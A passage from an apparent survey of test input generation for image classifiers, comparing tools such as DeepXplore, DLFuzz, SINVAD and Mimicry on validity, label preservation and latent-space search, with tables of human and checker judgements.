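DeepXplore lost failures both to invalid inputs and to changed labels. Its lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black. DLFuzz makes much smaller changes, and people accepted at least 96% of its images on every dataset. But on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, they no longer saw a 5 in half of its valid images, which is odd because DLFuzz's changes are supposed to be imperceptible. Some of the seeds may have been hard to read, since SVHN images are small and sometimes include neighbouring digits. If so, part of the label loss on SVHN comes from the dataset rather than the generators. Having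 the same assessors label the unaltered seeds would show how much.

DeepJanus did well on MNIST and badly on SVHN, where its outlines lose most of what makes up a house number in a photograph.

The estimates could undercount the network's mistakes. Suppose a generator turns a 5 into something that people read as a 1, and the network answers 7. The image no longer matches its original label, so it doesn't count as a true failure, but the network is still wrong about it.

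### How far to trust the estimates

The estimates cover only images on which the two assessors agreed. For SINVAD on SVHN, they agreed on 74 of the 100 images, leaving 26 with no verdict. They judged 67 of the 74 valid, and about six of those 67 had kept the label. DLFuzz has about 35 confirmed true failures on SVHN and 27 images with no verdict, so the true share could be between 35% and 62%. The 48% in the table is based on the assumption that the undecided images resemble the others. The undecided images are probably harder to read, which would make 48% a little too high.

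The ImageNet figures are much less certain. Feature Perturbations had a perfect score on 20 images, which is compatible with a true rate as low as about 86%. The assessors agreed on only 10 of SINVAD's 20 images, so its 50% is five images out of 10.

The use of a single starting class is a bigger limitation. Label preservation surely depends on how easily a class turns into its neighbours, and a 5 is a few strokes away from a 3, a 6 or an 8. Results for 0 or 1 could be quite different. The study also used only one network per dataset. Riccio and Tonella cite their earlier study of DeepJanus, in which failures found on a high-quality network were more likely to be invalid than those found on a poor one. This makes sense, because a good network gets most ordinary inputs right, so a generator has to move further from them to find an error. Raw failure counts will therefore tend to understate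 the difference between a good network and a bad one.

### The same digits under different checks

DLFuzz's MNIST images show how much the answer depends on the check. The table collects the results from both studies.

| Check | Study | Share of DLFuzz's digits rejected |
|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ | Dola and colleagues | 100% |
| VAE | Dola and colleagues | 36% to 46% for three classifiers, under 1% for the fourth |
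| VAE of the same design | Riccio and Tonella | 63% |
| SelfOracle | Riccio and Tonella | 15% |
| People | Riccio and Tonella | none |

Each study generated its own images, so the rows are not strictly comparable. SelfOracle's 15% is also doubtful, because another table in the same paper shows it accepting all 99 digits on which people agreed. Even so, the spread is very wide. A tester could discard all of these failures for not fitting the training distribution, or keep them all because the digits are legible.

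Riccio and Tonella report that the checkers accepted 84% of all generated images and agreed with people 78% of the time, which they call a good match. Both figures make the checkers look better than they are. The 84% is an average over three datasets, and it is raised by ImageNet, where both checkers accepted every image. The 78% is lower than the agreement testers would have got on this collection without a checker. Treating every image as valid would have matched human judgement on 96% of MNIST images, 81% of SVHN images and 88% of ImageNet images, or 88% on average.

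The checkers also did poorly on individual images. Both accepted all 19 MNIST images that people agreed showed no digit. The VAE checker of Dola and colleagues also rejected 138 readable digits, and SelfOracle rejected 60. Of the 19 unreadable images, 18 came from DeepXplore. If most of those were DeepXplore's nearly blank images, the result fits the earlier finding that density models give high scores to plain images.

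The checkers did slightly better on SVHN. The VAE checker rejected 40 of the 70 images that people found invalid, but it also rejected 78 that they found valid. SelfOracle, which Riccio and Tonella set to a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, rejected 29 invalid images and 47 valid ones, nearly all of them DeepJanus's colourless house numbers.

Riccio and Tonella suggest training validity checkers on images with imperceptible noise and adding information about meaning collected from people. Training on noisy images would probably make the checkers accept many of the DLFuzz digits they now reject. With either change, a checker could still miss a changed label, and Riccio and Tonella say generators should check labels separately. They also propose combining generators, with a latent-space tool creating new images, a checker filtering them, and a pixel-level tool using those that pass as seeds. The seeds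 would still need correct labels.

### Measuring naturalness instead

Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*, compared four generators without asking people to judge validity or labels. The four were DeepHunter and SINVAD, both mentioned earlier, along with DeepFault and AdvGAN. DeepFault identifies neurons that seem to contribute to errors and alters images to activate them. AdvGAN trains a GAN to produce small changes that fool the network.

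For each dataset, they drew ten sets of 100 correctly classified images as seeds. They assessed naturalness with LPIPS, which measures the difference between the features a trained network extracts from two images. A low score means the generated image looks similar to its seed. The table gives the share of generated images that the tested network misclassified, with the LPIPS score in brackets.

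| Generator | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | 38.2% (0.45) | 6.0% (0.23) | 2.3% (0.22) |
| DeepFault | 1.0% (0.17) | 90.0% (0.61) | 42.6% (0.44) |
| AdvGAN | 99.1% (0.12) | 83.8% (0.29) | 32.0% (0.30) |
| SINVAD | 89.0% (0.29) | 80.2% (0.56) | 100% (0.94) |

SINVAD's 100% failure rate on ImageNet is meaningless because its VAE couldn't represent such complex photographs and produced invalid images, some of them black. In Riccio and Tonella's study, SINVAD used a much stronger generative model for ImageNet, and people judged 60% of its images valid. The difference comes from the generative model, so a SINVAD result means little unless we know which model it used.

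Mzoughi and colleagues conclude that high failure rates tend to go with low naturalness. Their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet results broadly support this, but on MNIST, AdvGAN had both the highest failure rate and the best LPIPS score.

Failure rates also depend on whether the tester counts seeds or generated images. DeepHunter makes many images from each seed. On CIFAR-10, it found at least one failure for 72% of the seeds, but only 6% of the generated images were failures. Two papers could therefore report very different failure rates for the same run.

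LPIPS can't replace human judgment of the label because, like pixel distance, it measures only how far an image is from its seed. Mzoughi and colleagues acknowledge that other naturalness measures might give contradictory results, and that people are better judges but too slow for large collections.

### Reporting practice in 2026

The problem persists in newer work. In *FuzzInsight*, Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026) ran 84 configurations of a fuzzing tool based on DeepHunter on MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). They report 1,539,109 "corner cases", defined as altered images that the network misclassifies. The paper gives no figure for how many are valid or keep their label, but it says its replication package includes a validity assessment report on a sample of them.

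Three features of the method make the missing figure important:

- Vekariya and colleagues drop the usual limits on pixel distance. They argue that fog, rain, blur and changes in lighting alter the whole image and would break such limits even when they are realistic. This is reasonable, but it removes the main safeguard that earlier tools had for the label.
- Altered images that raise coverage go back into the queue, so the tool can change them again. The changes can add up, as they can in DeepHunter.
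- Some of their coverage criteria reward distance from the training data. With one of them, an altered image stays in the queue only if its internal representation lies further from the centre of its class than that of the image it came from.

A search that keeps images because they are drifting away from their class, without a limit on the drift, seems likely to produce some that no longer belong to it, though how many is an open question. The paper illustrates the corner cases with a house number 6 that is still easy to read but that the network classifies as a 5. This example shows that the 261,509 SVHN corner cases include true failures, but not what share of them are. If the share were 61%, as estimated for DeepXplore, about 100,000 of the corner cases would not be true failures. The tools make different changes to images, so the real number could be much lower or higher.

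The total also overstates the variety of faults. The 923,289 corner cases for CIFAR-100 came from only 7,400 seeds, about 125 per seed. Vekariya and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 partly because its low resolution can make generated images hard for people to recognise, but CIFAR-100 images have the same resolution.

The evaluation of XMutant included human checks of both validity and labels, whereas many of the studies surveyed by Guo and colleagues counted failures with no listed validity check. Guo and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to April 2025, call for more standardised evaluation.

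The effort of checking validity is not a good reason to skip it. A random sample of 400 images is enough to estimate the share of true failures to within about five percentage points, whether the tool generated ten thousand images or a million and a half. If two people judge each image, that takes 800 judgements, fewer than the 2,160 that Riccio and Tonella collected.

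## Adding the training distribution to the search for failures

A tester can run a validity checker on an existing generator's output and discard whatever it rejects. But the generator still wastes as much effort on invalid images, and for some networks almost no images remain after filtering. The alternative is to include the density model in the search. Suppose that greying a digit's background and thickening one of its strokes would lower the network's confidence equally. DeepXplore's objective doesn't favor either change, but if it also rewarded images that fit the training data, the search would thicken the stroke.

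Steering the search towards a high validity score can also lead it to images that the density model scores too highly. Filtering avoids this risk because the filter plays no part in generating the images.

### The joint objective

Dola and colleagues add the VAE's reconstruction probability, the score behind their checker, to the objective of a generator that uses gradient ascent. Their algorithm takes each seed x in turn and repeats the following steps:

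1. The program estimates the reconstruction probability of x from a single random latent vector. This estimate is obj2.
2. The program forms the joint objective, obj = obj1 + λ × obj2, where obj1 is the generator's own objective.
3. It computes the gradient of obj with respect to the pixels, applies the generator's constraints to the gradient, and moves x one step of size s in that direction.
4. It calculates the reconstruction probability of the new image.
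5. If the image is a failure and its reconstruction probability is at least the threshold α, the program saves it, updates the coverage and moves on to the next seed. Otherwise it returns to step 1 with the new image, until it reaches the maximum number of rounds.

The weight λ needs tuning because obj1 is made up of confidences and neuron outputs, while obj2 is a density whose scale depends on the data. If λ is too small, obj2 has no effect on the search. If it is too large, the search stays among typical images that the network gets right. Dola and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the best.

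The constraints in step 3 can also limit the VAE's influence on the search. Under DeepXplore's lighting change, the VAE can influence only whether the image gets brighter or darker, and cannot correct individual pixels. No term in the objective keeps the label unchanged, so label preservation still depends on the original generator.

### Results against DeepXplore with a filter

Dola and colleagues compared their method with DeepXplore plus a filter. Both methods started from the same 200 seeds per dataset and took up to 30 steps per seed. When the filter rejected a failure, DeepXplore kept searching, so it had several chances to find a valid one.

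Steering produced 5.6 times as many valid failures on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN, and cut the average time per valid failure from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. Neuron coverage was at least as high with steering for all eight networks. The table shows the published counts for each network and the time per valid failure calculated from those counts. The counts don't quite reproduce the averages above.

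| Network | Valid failures, steered | Valid failures, filtered | Minutes each, steered | Minutes each, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-1 | 29 | 1 | 3.3 | 103.8 |
| MNIST, LeNet-4 | 54 | 3 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 56 | 3 | 1.1 | 32.2 |
| MNIST, custom | 52 | 29 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-A | 17 | 12 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-B | 20 | 9 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| SVHN, ALL-CNN-C | 21 | 11 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
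| SVHN, VGG19 | 83 | 53 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

Most of the gain on MNIST comes from the three LeNet networks, for which filtering left only seven valid failures in total. For the other five networks, steering found about 1.7 times as many valid failures as filtering did, and for one of the five it took slightly longer per valid failure.

Dola and colleagues' technique generates many invalid images and saves only the valid ones, although they say it generates only valid inputs. For LeNet-1, the checker accepted 29 of the 882 failing images that the steered search produced. Across all eight networks, it accepted about 18% of the failing images from the steered search and 2% of those from plain DeepXplore. Steering therefore makes a failing image much more likely to be valid, but the final check is still necessary.

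The main weakness of this evidence is that the same VAE both guides the search and scores the resulting tests. The guided version maximises that score, so it would probably score higher even if the score were a poor measure of validity. Dola and colleagues had a PixelCNN++ checker whose results often differed from the VAE's, but they did not use it or human judges to assess the new tests. They acknowledge that they tried only one density model and one generator. Extending the method to a tool like DeepConcolic would be harder, because DeepConcolic solves equations instead of following a gradient.

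### Seeds that are both typical and fragile

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, use the distribution to decide where to search. They treat the probability of an image as the product of two parts, the probability of its general features and the probability of its exact pixels given those features. A VAE's encoder provides the features. Each training image i becomes a bell curve in the latent space with centre μᵢ and width σᵢ, and the density at a point z is the average of all n curves:

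Pr(z) ≈ (1/n) Σ K(z − μᵢ; σᵢ)

The method then ranks the available test images by the product of this density and a measure of how easily the network might fail nearby. Measuring that weakness directly would use up the testing budget, because it would mean searching for failures around every image. Huang and colleagues instead estimate it by comparing the network's output on the image with its outputs on images of other classes. A small gap to the nearest of these outputs suggests weakness. Across five datasets, the absolute correlation between this estimate and measured robustness was between 0.56 and 0.79.

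The density estimate is fairly coarse. The VAE for MNIST has eight latent dimensions and the one for SVHN has only four. When Huang and colleagues clustered the latent vectors, the clusters matched the true digits moderately well on MNIST (0.57, where 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on SVHN (about 0.01). A house-number image may therefore be rated probable because its colours or brightness are common, whatever digit it shows.

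### A local search that keeps changes small

Given a seed x with label y, Huang and colleagues look for an image x′ that maximises

J(x′, y) + α × L(x, x′), with ‖x − x′‖∞ ≤ r

J is the network's highest score for a wrong class minus its score for y, so a positive J means the network is wrong. L measures how similar the two images look, for example by the negative of their average squared pixel difference. Here α is a weight, not the threshold in Dola and colleagues' algorithm.

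The limit r is meant to keep the label correct. In common image datasets, images of different classes are at least 2r apart, so an image within r of a 5 can't also be within r of an image from another class. The limit is 0.1 for MNIST and 0.03 (about 8 of the 256 shades) for SVHN. This separation is a property of the images in a dataset and doesn't prove that people would give the changed image the same label, but with changes this small the label is very unlikely to be wrong.

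The search is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered images, combines the best ones and randomly mutates the results. It needs only the network's outputs. Rewarding similarity from the start can stop the population from ever reaching a failure, so the algorithm uses J alone until most of the images are failures, then adds L. If most of them stop being failures, it goes back to J alone.

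The table shows the share of 100 seeds for which each search found a failure. PGD is projected gradient descent, the attack that Simonetto and colleagues ran on loan applications.

| Search | MNIST, random seeds | MNIST, selected seeds | SVHN, random seeds | SVHN, selected seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 42% | 79% | 95% | 99% |
| Coverage-guided | 0.02% | 3% | 1% | 14% |
| Genetic algorithm | 21% | 68% | 84% | 99% |

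Choosing the seeds well helped every search, but PGD still found more failures than the genetic algorithm on MNIST. It was also faster, taking about 0.03 seconds against 204 seconds for the MNIST run with selected seeds. But the genetic algorithm's images look much more like the originals, which is its advantage. Huang and colleagues report that their method found failures for 37% of seeds on an MNIST network trained to resist attacks, compared with at most 5% for three standard attacks. The densities they list suggest that the attacks started from ordinary seeds, so some of this gap probably comes from seed selection.

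Selecting the most probable and fragile images narrows the tests, because those images could all come from a few high-probability regions of the latent space. Huang and colleagues list eight metrics, none of which measures variety, and they assume that inputs in use will follow the training distribution.

### Do latent-space methods miss pixel-level faults?

Huang and colleagues argue that a search over latent vectors misses failures caused by small pixel changes. A VAE's latent vector holds only the information needed for a reasonable reconstruction. A clean image of a 7 and the same image with faint noise get almost the same latent vector, and the decoder turns that vector into a clean 7. If the noise causes the network to fail, the search will never produce the failing image.

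This seems right for a VAE with four or eight latent dimensions, though a larger generative model would keep more detail. Their own method has the opposite limitation, because it never moves more than r from an existing image and so can't find a failure that requires a new pose or writing style.

They compared three methods on 100 seeds per dataset. The validity column uses the reconstruction-probability check of Dola and colleagues.

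| Dataset | Method | Failures judged valid | Average distance from seed | Limit r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Joint objective | 22.5% | 0.917 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Latent-space search | 98.5% | 0.558 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Hierarchical | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.1 |
| SVHN | Joint objective | 11.3% | 0.811 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | Latent-space search | 100% | 0.252 | 0.03 |
| SVHN | Hierarchical | 100% | 0.029 | 0.03 |

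The low figures for the joint objective seem contradictory because that algorithm saves only images that pass the check. Huang and colleagues may have counted failures before the final check. In Dola and colleagues' run on LeNet-5, the checker accepted 56 of 200 failing images (28%), close to the 22.5% here. The figure for SVHN is much lower than in the original experiments.

Huang and colleagues take the large distances as a sign that the label may no longer hold. Distance alone is weak evidence for this, because shifting a digit sideways can also change its pixels a lot without changing its label. Their example of a 7 that became a 1 is more convincing, and it is consistent with Riccio and Tonella's results for latent-space generators.

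### Putting a generative model in front of the network

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input in a region. A falsifier only looks for a counterexample. If the region contains all possible images, it includes random noise, for which the property usually doesn't hold.

Toledo, Shriver and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs*, restrict the region by joining a generative model M, such as a VAE's decoder, to the front of the tested network N. The combined network takes a latent vector and returns N's output for the decoded image. Existing tools can then work on the statement

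for every z in [−c, c]^d, N(M(z)) satisfies φ

where d is the number of latent numbers, c is a chosen bound and φ is the required property. The tools need no changes, because the combination is just a longer network with fewer inputs.

The appendix to *Distribution Models for Falsification and Verification of DNNs* gives examples of φ for a classifier of clothing. One requires that whenever the network's top class is "sneaker", the score for "sneaker" is closer to the score for "sandal" than to the score for "shirt". Such a property needs no seed and no correct label, so a changed label can't cause a false report, but it depends on somebody's view of how the classes should relate.

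Toledo and colleagues tested 20 properties of a small FashionMNIST classifier, five times each, with four falsifiers and three verifiers. Adding the generative model reduced the number of counterexamples found, for example from 85 to 71 with PGD. Most of the counterexamples that the falsifiers found with the model somewhat resembled clothes, while those they found without it looked like noise.

To measure quality, they rebuilt each image 100 times with a separate, larger VAE and averaged the similarity between the image and its copies. The median rose from under 0.1 to above 0.6. The counterexamples found with the model tended to score higher than real test images, which suggests the measure favours the smooth pictures that a VAE produces.

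They also tested 10 properties of DroNet, a network that steers a drone and estimates the probability of a collision. Without a generative model, PGD found a violation of every property in all five runs, 50 violations in total. With a VAE it found 28 violations covering six properties, and with a GAN only nine covering two. They did not use verifiers on DroNet because the tools could not handle networks and generative models of that size.

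### What a counterexample or a proof establishes

When a falsifier returns a latent vector, the tester can decode it and run the network on the resulting image. If the output violates the property, the network does fail on that image, but the image may be unrealistic because the generative model is imperfect. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) recommends inspecting the counterexample to decide whether the network or the generative model is at fault. An unrealistic image can show where the generative model needs more training data.

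Some verifiers replace the network's curved functions with looser bounds, so they may report a violation that doesn't occur in the real network. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022), which also joins a generative model to a classifier, calls such counterexamples spurious and tightens the bounds to remove them. Counterexamples from these verifiers need to be checked by running the exact network on the decoded image.

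A falsifier can miss counterexamples, so the four DroNet properties for which the search with the VAE found none may still be false, even for images that the VAE can produce. The number of counterexamples found can also depend on the bound c. In a FashionMNIST experiment by Toledo and colleagues, PGD found 25 with c = 0.25 and 95 with c = 1.25.

A completed proof is much stronger, but it covers only the images that M produces from the chosen region. One verifier, nnenum, proved 25 problems with the generative model. Toledo and colleagues expected no proofs on the original network alone and got none. There were only 20 properties, so the 25 must include repeated runs. The VAE had one hidden layer of 24 neurons and two latent variables, so the proofs cover a two-dimensional surface in the 784-dimensional space of images. Hardly any real photographs of shoes lie exactly on that surface. Toledo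 and colleagues say that such proofs need further work to ensure that the generative model is faithful to the data.

A given bound c also covers less of the latent distribution as the number of latent dimensions grows. Toledo and colleagues say that c = 5 covers 99.99994% of the distribution, but this figure is for a single dimension. With c = 3, the region holds 99.5% of the distribution in two dimensions, but only about 25% in the 512 dimensions of their drone models.

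*VeriFlow* (2024) defines the region by the density of a flow-based model. Because the model is reversible, every real image has its own latent vector, so the region can include real photographs. But the highest densities may belong to very plain images, as Nalisnick and colleagues found with Glow. In *VeriFlow*'s experiments, the verifiers' running time grew only linearly with the depth of the tested network.

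*What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2023) argues that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for real systems, partly because verifiers can handle only a limited number of neurons or changing inputs. It proposes statistical guarantees instead, which bound the probability of failure on inputs weighted by how often they occur in use.

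## Generating tests in the latent space of VAEs and GANs

Toledo and colleagues' falsifiers searched the latent space of a generative model for violations of a written property, whereas latent-space test generators search it for inputs that the tested network gets wrong. These generators rely on the claim that decoding a latent vector gives a plausible image. Kang and colleagues, who introduced SINVAD, state this formally by treating the decoder as a function from latent vectors to 𝒟, the set of plausible images. If this were exactly true, testers wouldn't need a validity checker.

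The claim can't be exactly true, because the decoder only learns to rebuild images from vectors that the encoder produces in training. It also doesn't cover labels, since a 4 and a 9 both belong to 𝒟.

### SINVAD

Kang and colleagues use two search procedures. To test the plausibility claim, they start from a random vector:

1. They draw a latent vector from the standard bell-shaped distribution.
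2. They add a random number to one element of the vector and decode the result.
3. They measure how surprising the image is to the tested network, meaning how far its internal activations are from those on the training images. They keep the change if it brings the surprise closer to a target value.
4. They move on to the next element.

Kang and colleagues ran the same search directly on pixels for comparison. The two final images had similar scores, but the pixel search produced something like static and the latent search produced something like a digit. This supports the claim, but the evidence is thin because they show only one pair of images and did not use independent judges. Riccio and Tonella describe a variant that uses the network's output scores to favour one-element changes that make a wrong answer more likely.

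To find failures near a known image, SINVAD encodes a seed i₀ with the encoder E and runs a genetic algorithm on the latent vectors. The algorithm minimises

f(i) = ∞ if the network gives i the same class as i₀, and |E(i) − E(i₀)| otherwise

The result is the image closest to the seed in latent space for which the network's prediction changes. The algorithm sets no fixed limit on this distance. Its starting population is scattered because it adds random noise to every element of the seed's latent vector, with the same spread as the latent distribution. The digit VAE has 400 latent elements, so some of the starting images may already show a different digit.

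### Feature Perturbations

Feature Perturbations, the method of Dunn and colleagues, doesn't start from a real image. It uses a conditional GAN to create an image of a chosen class y and takes y as the correct label. It then changes the activations inside the GAN. If gᵢ is the GAN's i-th layer, the altered layer computes

gᵢ′(o) = gᵢ(o) + pᵢ

where o is the output of the previous layer and pᵢ holds one adjustment per neuron. The adjustments start at zero. The method changes them by following a gradient until the tested network prefers a chosen wrong class by a set margin. Early layers control large features such as an object's shape and position, and later layers control texture and edges. In the ImageNet tests, Dunn and colleagues changed only the first six of the GAN's 18 layers.

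To protect the label, they limit the combined size of the adjustments. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) attribute a stricter rule to them: every latent value must stay between the lowest and highest values seen in training. The descriptions of Feature Perturbations contain looser precautions. In *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020) present an earlier version of the method that scales each adjustment by the standard deviation of the neuron's normal activations. For digits, they made the changes before the GAN's ReLUs, because later changes could produce negative values that the next layer never received in training.

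The method can reveal faults that pixel-level tools can't. Dunn and colleagues trained a classifier on biased photographs so that it called a building a palace under a clear sky and a castle under a cloudy one. They then generated images that switched the classifier's label from one class to the other. The sky changed in the direction that matched this bias in 67% of the tests that started from a palace and 73% of those that started from a castle. For a classifier that told mugs from cups by which side the handle was on, only about 15% of the tests showed the fault. Dunn and colleagues judged these images themselves.

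The GAN also limits which faults the method can find. One classifier used leaves to tell oranges from lemons. Leaves were removed in 69% of the tests that started from an orange, but added in only 11% of those that started from a lemon. Dunn and colleagues think this is because the GAN rarely generates lemons with leaves.

### How often the GAN's own label is wrong

Five people labeled the images in the 2020 experiments by majority vote. For each classifier, they judged about 192 unaltered GAN images and rejected about 53 of them (28%) because they didn't match the intended class. The tested classifier had already assigned all of these images to that class. The 2021 paper cites these experiments as evidence that the GAN consistently produces the intended class, which seems to overstate the results.

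Dunn and colleagues report that about 80% of altered images kept the label of their seed. In the 2020 procedure, people judged an altered image only after accepting its seed. If the 80% refers to accepted seeds, a tester who skipped the check on seeds could expect about 0.72 × 0.80 = 58% of the tests to be labelled correctly. The method's perfect score on ImageNet in Riccio and Tonella's study came from 20 images of pizza, an easy class to recognise.

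Wrong labels also complicate a comparison with pixel-level tests. Dunn and colleagues took tests made for one classifier and ran them on two others trained on pixel-level attacks. These hardened networks answered 56% and 53% of the pixel-level tests correctly, close to their ordinary ImageNet accuracy of 58% and 55%. They answered only 27% and 24% of the Feature Perturbations tests correctly. Wrong labels on a fifth of those tests would reduce a score of 58% only to about 46%, so the hardened networks probably have weaknesses that pixel-level tests miss. But if many seeds were wrong as well, the true gap would be much smaller.

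### Manifold-based generation

*Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder both receive the class as an extra input. The manifold is the low-dimensional surface near which real images are assumed to lie. The test generator picks a class and a latent vector, decodes them into an image, and records a failure if the classifier predicts a different class. To avoid near copies, it discards a failure whose latent vector is too close to that of an earlier failure of the same class.

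Testers using an ordinary VAE draw latent vectors from a standard normal distribution, but the vectors that the encoder assigns to real images may not exactly follow that distribution. A random draw can therefore land in a region with no training images, where the decoder has learned nothing useful. To try to fix this, Byun and colleagues train a second VAE on the latent vectors of the first. They draw a vector from the second VAE's latent space, decode it into a latent vector for the first, and decode that into an image.

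They can also search the latent space instead of drawing at random. Their objective for a latent vector u is

C(u) = w₁ × o₁(u) + w₂ × o₂(u), with o₂(u) = Σ exp(−uᵢ²)

The term o₁ rises with the tested network's uncertainty, which is estimated by switching off random neurons and measuring how much the output varies. The term o₂ rewards vectors near the centre of the latent space, because a vector far from it may confuse the network simply by decoding to a strange image. In two dimensions, the bell curve is about 3,000 times denser at (1, 1) than at (3, 3), so the decoder was trained on far fewer vectors near (3, 3).

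When the latent space has many dimensions, hardly any random vectors lie near its centre, so rewarding closeness to the centre pushes the search away from typical vectors. With 32 dimensions, a typical vector has an o₂ of about 58% of the maximum, and the search can raise it further only by moving towards the centre. Images there are probably recognisable but bland, so a large w₂ would steer the search away from peculiar digits.

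### A small share of bad labels can spoil many failures

Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, measured how many failures from this kind of generator are valid. They drew latent vectors at random and tested a digit classifier with 99.15% accuracy on validation data. They collected 1,000 failures from 300,256 generated images in about six minutes. They then spent 28 minutes checking the failures by hand and kept 663. The other 337 were too confusing for a person or had the wrong label.

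The rejected images were only about 0.11% of everything the generator produced, but they made up a third of the failures. This is because a failure is a disagreement between the network and the generator's label, and a good network disagrees with nearly every bad label. Suppose a share b of generated images have bad labels and the network is wrong on a share e of the rest. The bad labels then make up roughly

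b / (b + e)

of the reported failures. Here b is 0.11% and e is 0.22%, which gives one third. If developers improved the network until e was 0.11%, bad labels would make up half of the failures, even though the generator hadn't changed.

The network failed on 0.33% of the generated digits and 0.85% of the real validation digits. The generated digits were therefore easier on the whole, so a plausible image from a VAE isn't necessarily a hard test. Byun and Rayadurgam describe the 663 generated digits they kept as peculiar but readable handwriting, which is what a tester would want.

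### Vectors far from the training data

A search can leave the well-covered part of the latent space much faster than random sampling. Maryam and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that reduces the gap between the network's confidence in the expected class and in the highest-scoring other class. If a generation brings no improvement, the algorithm doubles the size of its random changes.

Their rule of keeping each value between the training minimum and maximum helps, but it treats each value separately. In a latent space with 100 dimensions, a typical vector has a length of about 10. If the training values range from −4 to 4, a vector with 4 in every position satisfies the rule but has a length of 40, so it is far from any training image.

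Maryam and colleagues start their VAE searches from encoded test images, which have known labels, and their GAN searches from random vectors plus a requested class. They found that VAEs were sufficient for simple data such as MNIST, while diffusion models produced more valid failures on complex photographs.

### Why the most convincing images can have the wrong label

A trained VAE places similar images near one another. In Byun and colleagues' two-dimensional map of MNIST, the 4s and 9s lie side by side and partly overlap. A path from a clear 4 into the 9s passes through images that could be either before reaching clear 9s. A search that tries to lower the tested network's confidence in "4" can easily do so by following this path, but the expected label "4" will then be wrong.

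Kang and colleagues' evidence for plausibility also points to this problem. They blended two images i₀ and i₁ in the latent space with

iₜ = D((1 − t) × E(i₀) + t × E(i₁))

where D is the decoder and t runs from 0 to 1. They compared the result with a blend of the raw pixels by plotting the network's activations along each path. The pixel blend went straight through regions that held few real images. The latent blend spent little time there and more time among real images. That makes the images along the path more plausible, but it also means that a search leaving one class soon arrives among good examples of another.

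This fits SINVAD's results on house numbers, where only 9% of the valid images kept their digit. A density model may make the problem worse, since it is more likely to reject an oddly drawn 5 than a clean 1. Giving the class to the decoder helps, because the decoder learns to draw that class from any latent vector, but Byun and Rayadurgam still found wrong labels.

### Mimicry and images between two classes

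Mimicry, which Weißl and others introduced in 2025, looks for images near the border between two classes on purpose. It uses StyleGAN, a type of GAN that first converts a random vector z into an intermediate vector w. Each layer of the image generator receives w separately, so a tester can take the settings for some layers from one image and those for other layers from another. This is called style mixing. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, built on Mimicry and used this procedure:

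1. Generate an image of class c and check that the network confidently answers c.
2. List the rival classes that come next in the network's confidence.
3. Blend a rival's vector into the original's at selected layers, with a weight λ between 0 and 1.
4. Use a binary search, which halves the range of λ at each step, to find the smallest λ that changes the network's answer. Reject blends that differ too much from the starting image in structure or pixel values.

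Choosing a rival in advance takes less computation than trying every direction. However, the binary search may miss the smallest λ that changes the answer if the answer switches back and forth as λ grows.

The images it finds are near the network's border between classes, which may differ from where people would put it. If people still clearly see class c, the image has one correct label and the network is wrong. If people are also undecided, there is no single correct answer. Kang and colleagues show a SINVAD image that could be a 4 or a 9. Under Riccio and Tonella's definition, it isn't a valid test because nobody could confidently label it. A tester could instead accept either answer and count only other answers, such as 7, as failures.

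Ambiguous images can still be useful for checking whether a network is appropriately unsure. Kang and colleagues switched off random neurons in a digit network and measured how much its confidences varied. The variation was 0.75 on their border images and 0.14 on ordinary test digits. They take this as a sign that the images lie near the network's border, but a good network's confidences should also vary more on digits that people can't identify.

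Border searches can also compare pairs of classes without deciding each image's label. Kang and colleagues counted how often a search starting from one digit reached an image the network classified as a chosen other digit. They then trained networks on data with a growing share of the labels for 0 and 1 mixed up. The search's success rate rose earlier than the error rate on the ordinary test set, which suggests that the success rate can reveal a training fault even if many individual images are ambiguous.

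### Truncation

Merabishvili and colleagues tested whether moving vectors closer to the average improves the images. The technique, called truncation, replaces w with

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

where w̄ is the average vector and ψ lies between 0 and 1. At ψ = 1 nothing changes, and at ψ = 0.6 the vector moves 40% of the way to the average. Truncation also shrinks the distance between any two vectors by the same factor ψ, so some loss of variety is built in.

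They continued each run until it had produced 25 border cases. Two assessors who did not know the truncation level then judged whether each image was a valid example of its original class, which covers both recognisability and label preservation. The assessors discussed disagreements until they agreed, so doubtful images also received a yes or a no, whereas Riccio and Tonella discarded them.

The table shows the share of images judged valid, with diversity in brackets. Diversity is the average LPIPS distance between the valid images, so a higher figure means more variety.

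| Setting | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 44% (0.194) | 92% (0.240) | 52% (0.424) |
| ψ = 0.9 | 48% (0.224) | 96% (0.236) | 52% (0.404) |
| ψ = 0.8 | 64% (0.215) | 100% (0.173) | 64% (0.400) |
| ψ = 0.7 | 56% (0.190) | 100% (0.203) | 60% (0.406) |
| ψ = 0.6 | 80% (0.152) | 96% (0.166) | 68% (0.383) |
| ψ = 0.5 | 68% (0.143) | 100% (0.170) | 64% (0.338) |
| ψ adapted to each seed | 60% (0.252) | 88% (0.214) | 52% (0.421) |
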